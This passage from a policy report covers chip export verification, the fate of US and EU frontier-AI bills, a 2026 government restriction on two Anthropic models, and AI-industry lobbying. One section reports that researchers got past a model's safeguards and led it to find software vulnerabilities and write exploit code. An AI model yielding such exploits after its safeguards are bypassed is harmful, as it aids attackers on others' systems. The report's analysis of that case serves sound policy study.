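| Random requests to return a chip | No | High |
| Location by response time | No | High |
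| Live video inspection, by fixed or hand-held camera | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Stricter checks on who the buyer is | Yes | Medium |
| Audits of the seller's checks on buyers | Similar checks exist | Medium |
| Audits of the compute that cloud providers supply to each customer | No | Medium |
| Tracing a sample of chips through export documents | Similar checks exist | Low |
| Comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business | Similar checks exist | Low |

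These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results. "High" is supposed to mean that even well-resourced buyers linked to a state would find the check hard to evade. That rating seems generous for location by response time, since the paper lists several ways around it and nobody has reported testing it against a determined opponent.

On-site inspections can fail too. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers attached, in place of servers they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the machines work and verify the identity of whoever shows them around.

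Random return requests avoid the visit. The government would pick a few serial numbers and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, so a small number of requests should not disrupt them much. The sample could be very small. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had really left the country, the chance that ten random requests would include at least one of them is

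1 − (86,000 ÷ 136,000)^10 ≈ 99%

More requests are needed when a smaller share of the chips is missing. If 1% were missing, ten requests would have only about a 10% chance of finding a missing chip, and a 95% chance would take about 300 requests. The scheme also needs a register of who owns each chip, which does not exist yet, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake.

The audits of cloud providers have become more relevant since the paper came out, because under the BIS rule of November 2026 exporters need to know whether a data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. Auditors could estimate this from the provider's bills and records of which customer used which chips. A customer could still divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share information. BIS has too few staff to do most of this work itself. The paper proposes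 accredited private auditors, but the government has not set up an accreditation system.

### Is the chip part of a large cluster?

A chip's location doesn't show whether it works alone or with 30,000 others. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and see how they are connected, but chips in different buildings can train a model together. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but have only a very slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to receive questions and send back text, but too slow for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run.

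By a rough calculation, the link has to be much slower than one gigabyte per second to hinder training split between several groups. Suppose the groups train a model with 70 billion weights and periodically exchange a two-byte update for every weight, which comes to 140 gigabytes per exchange. At one gigabyte per second, a limit that Ansari mentions from an earlier US discussion, each exchange takes 140 seconds. That is no obstacle to a method like the one Ansari describes, in which the participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the same exchange takes 39 hours, but the link can still carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second.

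A limit on communication can separate training from answering users only if it is strict, and it would have to get stricter as training methods come to need less communication. A strict limit would also hinder legitimate uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, provided inspectors could monitor the hardware. Ansari expects limits on external connections to be feasible in the near term but calls limits built into the chips speculative.

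### What is the cluster computing?

Training and inference leave different traces in power use, memory use and network traffic. Ansari cites a test in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. This is one of the few real measurements in the field, but the users were not trying to hide their work, and nobody has systematically tested such software against people who do. Power use alone is even weaker evidence, because a climate simulation can also run at high power for weeks, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

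Scher and Thiergart assume that the opponent is a state and want the data centre's operator to account for the chips' time. Inspectors would first count the chips and install security cameras so that none could leave unnoticed. The operator would then keep a record of what each chip did. To check the record, the inspectors would repeat a sample of the work in a separate data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. The operator would pass if the unverified hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

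The 10^26 FLOP run from the first section takes 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours in that time. Inspectors who wanted to rule out such a run would have to verify

1 − 70 ÷ 240 ≈ 71%

of the site's work. If the country had ten such sites that could train together, the unverified hours at all of them would count towards the same 70 million, and the inspectors would have to verify 97%. Distributed training therefore makes the accounting much more demanding, and Scher and Thiergart conclude that even fairly small data centres might need monitoring.

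A secure processor attached to each AI chip could reduce the need for access to the developer's code. It would save occasional snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and destroy its own secrets or disable the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but Ansari quotes the designers of this approach as saying that strong physical security could take several years.

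Inspections and cameras could start as soon as governments agreed to them, though whether rival states would let each other's inspectors in is a political question. Most of the other methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, which need no new technology. Mauricio Baker and colleagues have since set out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

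### How ready the mechanisms are, and against whom

Ansari's review covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor how people use compute, six verify their claims and seven enforce rules. It sorts them by readiness. Some appear in more than one class because a simple version is ready but a secure one is not.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
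| Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Location by response time, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research: plausible but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

The classes reflect Ansari's own reading of the published literature. Secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies may have got further.

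Counting operations on the chip would do the most to enforce compute thresholds. The circuits would take up little of the chip, but they are difficult to protect from its owner. One design scatters 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers built those counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat.

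How secure a mechanism has to be depends on the opponent. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly look for flaws in software, and chips that accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer can prevent much of this. A well-funded smuggler in a country with lax enforcement can also attack the hardware. The security features on today's chips were designed to protect cloud customers from each other, not to resist an opponent who has the chip in hand. A state can take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more that a state could compromise every chip of a given model by tampering with its design or the factory.

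Ansari concludes that hardware can be good enough without being unbreakable. For companies and smugglers, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For states, cheating has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as it does with the seals and cameras used in nuclear inspections. This standard suits export controls better than a ban on dangerous training, because the evidence might turn up after the model was finished.

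On-chip mechanisms might also arrive too late. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, plus about 4 more years until enough chips have them. If work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chip manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for such mechanisms to be imposed until roughly 2032 at worst and 2036 at best.

### Objections from chip makers, sellers and owners

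Nvidia's main public objection is about security. In August 2025 the company argued that building remote off-switches or secret access into its products would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a good argument against remote shutdown, because if one authority could stop chips around the world, a stolen key or a software fault could stop them too. Importing countries would also not want to give the United States that power. Some designers propose requiring several governments to agree before a chip stops, but nobody has worked out the details. The argument is much weaker against location checks, which only require the chip to sign a number. Nvidia evidently accepts this distinction, since it now makes some customers use a tool that reports location.

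Some checks also intrude on privacy more than others. A response time reveals roughly where a chip is and nothing about its work. Through Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia can see how heavily its customers use their chips, which they might not want a supplier to know. Verifying a chip's work is the most intrusive. A developer could in principle use secure areas on the chip to prove that it followed a rule without revealing its model, but Ansari found that Nvidia's version did not yet cover many chips working together. Intel's older version for ordinary processors has had a series of security flaws.

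Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, sales chief at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin feared that the new American rules would slow sales to honest customers and end up "vilifying an entire region". But his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. Verification could therefore increase sales if the government granted licences faster in return, though one reseller's opinion is weak evidence.

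The hardest objection to answer is that millions of chips are already in use. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the H100, H200 and H20, but its cryptographic check does not work on them. The H100 prototype suggests that new firmware could add location checks to some older chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Today's chips will matter less over time, because at recent growth rates they will make up only about 6% of the world's stock after three years. That helps a government that wants to keep a rival behind the frontier, but it helps much less with a ban on training runs above a fixed size, because a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for nearly 70 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

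## What happened to proposed laws on frontier AI and chips

Chip owners have little reason to install location checks or admit inspectors unless the law requires it. Since 2023, politicians in the United States and Europe have proposed many laws on frontier AI and chips. What happened to those proposals is the best available evidence of what a government will adopt.

The table covers the main cases up to December 9, 2026. Several concern preemption, which means that federal law displaces state law.

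| Measure | Main proposal | Main cuts or delays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Reports on very large training runs and clusters; customer checks by cloud providers | Detailed rules never finished | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, shutdown ability, audits, lawsuits over severe harm, customer checks by cloud providers | New state regulator | Vetoed September 2024 |
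| California SB 53, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection, audits | Audits | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar duties; ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release ban; 90% of the maximum fine | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Similar duties plus annual independent audits | Audits wait until 2028 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
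| EU AI Act, 2024 | Documentation for all general-purpose models; risk reduction and incident reports for the largest | Enforcement starts a year after the duties | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Ten-year ban | All of it, by 99 votes to 1 | Failed July 2025 |
| Preemption order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against state AI laws; conditions on federal funding | – | In force, but displaces no state law |
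| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state laws about AI development; federal audits | – | Not law |
| Testing order, June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government to new models | Access period cut from 90 days to 30 | In force; details unpublished |
| Export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Licence for any foreign national's access to two models | – | Enforced for 18 days, then withdrawn |
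| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | American buyers served before chips go to China | All of it | Passed the Senate; dropped December 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on foreign remote use of controlled technology | – | Passed the House 369–22, January 2026; not law |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China | – | Passed a House committee 42–2; now in the defence bill |
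| Chip Security Act | Location checks on exported chips | – | Now in the defence bill |

### Two California bills and their copies

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. Cloud companies would have had to check any customer who bought enough compute to train such a model. Legislators dropped a planned state regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

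Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same sponsor and the same 10^26 threshold, so that objection can't fully explain the veto. The bills differ more in what they require. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents, but unlike the vetoed bill, it has no shutdown requirement or customer checks. An earlier draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

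This is an unusually clean comparison for legislation, but other things had also changed by 2025. An expert group convened by Newsom had recommended transparency rules, Anthropic endorsed the 2025 bill, and the leading developers already published similar frameworks voluntarily. For compute governance, the most important loss was SB 1047's customer checks, the only major provision that would have regulated access to compute rather than just using compute to decide which models the law covered.

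New York also weakened its rules, but within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought the text close to SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. For a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, the maximum first fine fell from 2% of annual revenue to 0.2%.

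Within a year, Illinois enacted the audit requirement that California had dropped in 2025. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits don't start until 2028, which leaves time for Congress to override them.

### Europe's slower start

The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the largest models also have duties on systemic risk. These rules began to apply in August 2025, but the code of practice that explains how to comply came out only three weeks earlier, more than two months late.

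The European Commission had no power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but it did not change the timetable for the general-purpose duties.

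Under the Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine therefore rises with the company's revenue, unlike in California and New York. The Commission has been enforcing the Act for only four months, so it is not yet clear whether it would take a popular American model off the market.

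### The 2023 order and the fight over state law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further on compute than any later American measure aimed at domestic developers. It called for reports on large training runs and identity checks on cloud providers' customers (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for both but finished neither before President Trump revoked the order. Bernabei and colleagues had argued that the main constraint on such rules was political rather than technical, and the revocation fits that view.

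With no federal law, the states wrote their own, and AI companies asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied a softer version to federal broadband money. A compromise collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The opposition was smaller than that margin suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he was certain to lose. Supporters tried again to override state laws through that year's defence bill and failed.

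Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. According to *March 2026*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, the order does not itself preempt any state law. It directs federal agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits against state AI laws, new guidance on existing statutes, and conditions on federal funding. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, the law firm Jenner & Block expected California and Colorado to be the main targets.

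An order can't do much more than this. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can override a valid state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since that order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The White House seems to have accepted that it needs Congress. In March 2026 it published four pages of recommendations for a federal law (Tree of Woe, *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II*, 2026).

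The most serious attempt at such a law came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their 269-page bill, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

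No federal law had displaced the state laws by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Preemption could weaken or strengthen regulation, depending on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Twice-yearly audits, for example, would be stricter than anything in SB 53.

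### How the government took two models offline

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an order about such models. On May 21 the White House called off the signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders objected by phone. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, one objection was that voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement. Trump signed a shorter version on June 2.

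Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The threshold is therefore based on capability, not compute. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

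On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter ordering the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was switching both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

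The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) relates Sacks's account, in which the flaw was grave and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the flaw as narrow, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in the results of these tests, but other researchers could check them.

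The letter cited a risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use the models, according to Gizmodo, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It did not mention hacking. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reports.

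Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew the letter on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also more often refused harmless requests. The company also agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

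At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on June 26. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case.

### Is this licensing, and is it lawful?

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the voluntary framework has become licensing in practice. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, warns that a president could secretly favour one company or political party. The free-market R Street Institute likewise calls the June letter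 the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to two companies in June, though an ordinary licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. The government also delayed the companies' releases rather than refusing them permanently. Nobody outside the government knows how it would treat a developer that declined to cooperate and had no foreign users.

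Commerce imposed the licence requirement through an "is informed" letter, and the legal basis for most of what the letter did is weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, but never so broadly. The dispute is about whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model.

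The problem, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but never its weights or source code. Commerce also applied a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, to foreigners from all countries.

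The government could reply that foreign developers might distil Fable, so access may eventually give away part of the technology. It could also reply that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they explain how to build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein finds the second theory arguable, but thinks it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work. The government's case is much stronger for the weights, because a foreign employee who can copy them has the technology itself.

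No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23 to have the order cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Its complaint argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export-control statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban*, 2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

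The export-control statute also exempts BIS from most of the usual rules on judicial review, so a company that sued BIS would have to show that the agency broke the statute itself or the Constitution. A free-speech claim is possible, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

A legally doubtful power can still be effective, because Anthropic had no practical way to wait for a court while its newest models were offline, and other developers noticed. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS has ways to restrict a model's spread if its developer avoids the voluntary route. The arrangement will probably last as long as this administration wants it to and developers believe the threat.

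A statute would make the government's power to restrict models more durable, and some organizations want one. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process with clear standards. The Center for American Progress also supports a temporary power to restrict models, with court review and a possible override by Congress. It cites the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts.

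The June episode shows that an American government will block the release of a frontier model if it is worried enough. It is much weaker evidence that a government would stop training. The letter set no limit on Anthropic's compute and left its American staff free to train a successor. But it barred foreign employees from the models, and Rozenshtein warns that this could have excluded some of the people needed to fix the problem.

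### The chip bills

Congress has been more willing to restrict chip sales to China than AI models at home, but the chip bills still took more than one attempt. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate passed it as part of its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

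The next package has advanced further. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three chip measures to the following year's defence bill, and China's government denounced the plan, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, approved it on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

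The negotiated text of the US defence bill came out on December 8. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The bill was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and then needed final votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip provisions will probably become law unless someone removes them.

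The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. This would change little at first, because the administration has allowed only the older H200. More importantly, the president could no longer approve Blackwell sales on his own, as he did with the H200. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months. Nvidia now offers voluntary tools for this, and the checks will become mandatory if the bill passes in a similar form.

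Mandatory checks on chips could raise a legal question that the courts left open in 2016. Bernabei and colleagues recall that the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock a suspect's iPhone, but found another way in before any judge could decide whether the government may compel a company to give such help. Chipmakers probably have a weaker case than Apple did, since the government can make a location check a condition of an export licence. A requirement for chips inside the United States would be easier to challenge.

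The Remote Access Security Act, which is separate from the three measures, aims to clarify that export controls cover some kinds of foreign remote access to American computing, according to Tang and Tran. BIS has since dealt with part of the problem through its November rule on foreign data centres, which regulates the export of the chips instead of their remote use. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. The bill could also matter for models, because treating remote use as an export would give the government a firmer basis for another letter like the one in June.

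The 2026 package got further than the GAIN AI Act. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits bipartisan criticism of Nvidia's chief executive and of the company's compliance with export controls. That may explain the last few days, but the measures had been in preparation for months, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported Scott's support by midday on the day Huang testified to his committee. The H200 decision and the smuggling cases probably mattered too. The bills also differed, since GAIN AI dealt with which customers get served first and AI OVERWATCH is a plain ban.

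### Do disclosure rules pass more easily than limits?

The state and European laws fit the pattern. Four sets of mainly disclosure duties became law: SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, SB 315 and the EU's rules. Two proposals with stronger controls failed: SB 1047 and New York's release ban. If the type of rule made no difference and two of the six had to fail, the chance that both failures would fall on the stronger proposals is

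2/6 × 1/5 = 1/15 ≈ 7%

Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the six as independent, while New York borrowed from California and legislators everywhere knew about the veto of SB 1047. The classification is also debatable, since SB 1047 contained disclosure duties too and the EU Act includes a power to withdraw models. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and a table of famous cases leaves out the modest disclosure bills that died unnoticed.

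The pattern doesn't hold outside those laws. Biden's reporting requirement lasted fifteen months, while chip export controls, which are outright limits, have survived since 2022 under presidents of both parties. The strictest action against a frontier model was also a limit, which the government imposed by letter. Legislatures have mostly asked their own companies for information, while the tougher restrictions have targeted foreigners or come from the executive branch.

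That is bad news for a cap on training, which would have to bind a country's own developers, as nothing in the table does. The Sanders bill and California's SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that goes to frontier research, will directly test whether such limits can pass. There are too few cases to tell why limits on domestic developers have failed so far. Legislators may have doubted that the risks justified them, feared losing ground to China, or given in to the companies, and the votes would look much the same in each case.

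## Lobbying and campaign spending by the AI industry

If companies swayed votes on AI bills, public records should contain some trace of it, because US law requires companies to report their lobbying spending and campaign groups to report most of their election spending. These records are much better evidence of how much a company spent than of what it asked for or whether it got it.

### What the disclosure rules reveal

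US law requires a company to report every quarter roughly how much it spent on lobbying the federal government, along with the names of its lobbyists, the issues they worked on and the agencies they contacted. The company doesn't have to say which side it took, which officials it spoke to or how it divided the money among issues. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time on lobbying don't count as lobbyists, so a chief executive can call the president without being named in the report.

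Outside lobbying firms also file reports, which makes it easy to count the same spending twice. A company's own figure should already include what it paid those firms, so the database behind LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* counts only the larger of the two. Some sources don't seem to do this. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $4.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, but the figures in Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* add up to $3.8 million.

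The EU's Transparency Register is less precise about spending, which organisations estimate within a band, but disclosure of meetings is better because the European Commission publishes which lobbyists its commissioners and managers met. The register doesn't cover lobbying of national governments, although they negotiate EU laws. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, after the French developer Mistral had lobbied its own government on the subject. Most of that lobbying would not appear in the register.

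Election money in the United States goes largely through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. They have to name their donors, which political nonprofits usually don't, but their spending can still be hard to follow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the largest AI super PAC network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

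Advertising can also create an appearance of public support. Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with that network, promotes a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on adverts to collect the names, or about a dollar each.

### Lobbying totals since 2023

The 2025 figures for the larger companies come from the reform group Issue One, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and by Raw Story. Those for the first half of 2026 come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Nvidia's 2024 total comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's 2023 total from Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The other early figures come from federal filings or Issue One's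 growth rates.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | – | $14.8 million | $16.6 million | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | – | $10.3 million | $10.1 million | About $5 million |
| Nvidia | – | $640,000 | $4.9 million | – |
| Anthropic | $210,000 | – | $3.4 million | $3.5 million |
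| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.8 million | Just under $3 million | $2.2 million |

Anthropic's 2025 total is the sum of its reported quarters. Google's two most recent figures may not be comparable, because Issue One seems to count more of Alphabet's lobbying than other sources do. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $650,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 in the second, according to Axios (2025). Its filing also covered digital assets and money-laundering rules.

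Lobbying spending has grown fastest at the newer companies. Anthropic's rose about 16-fold in two years and Nvidia's nearly eightfold in one, while Microsoft's hardly changed. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company.

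Meta's lobbying total overstates its spending on AI lobbying, because the company also lobbies on privacy, online safety and taxes. Bloomberg Government estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That is a record, but only 2.4% of the $5.33 billion LegiList counts for all federal lobbying that year.

### The campaign groups

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to campaign groups before the 2026 elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which argues for stricter limits on such money. The groups copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach of building a large fund, rewarding friendly candidates in both parties and punishing a few opponents.

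Leading the Future, a political network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission.

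Public First, its main rival, wants binding safety rules and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections. This restriction probably matters less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

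Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to make AI industry money a liability for the candidates who benefit from it. Their backers include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

Meta set up its own political groups to influence state legislatures, where most AI laws have passed. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million, with $45 million going to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a group in California. The usual tallies of political spending aimed at Congress don't include this money.

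Groups favouring more AI safeguards outspent groups favouring light regulation in the congressional races, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Of the $72.3 million that Gage counts, groups favouring more safeguards spent $44.4 million and groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million. Another count puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

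### One primary and a Democratic wave

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a slightly higher total for the race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First supporting him. Bores lost, although Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

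Leading the Future then became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. The candidates it backed in two other competitive races, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost. It finished with more than $20 million unspent. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

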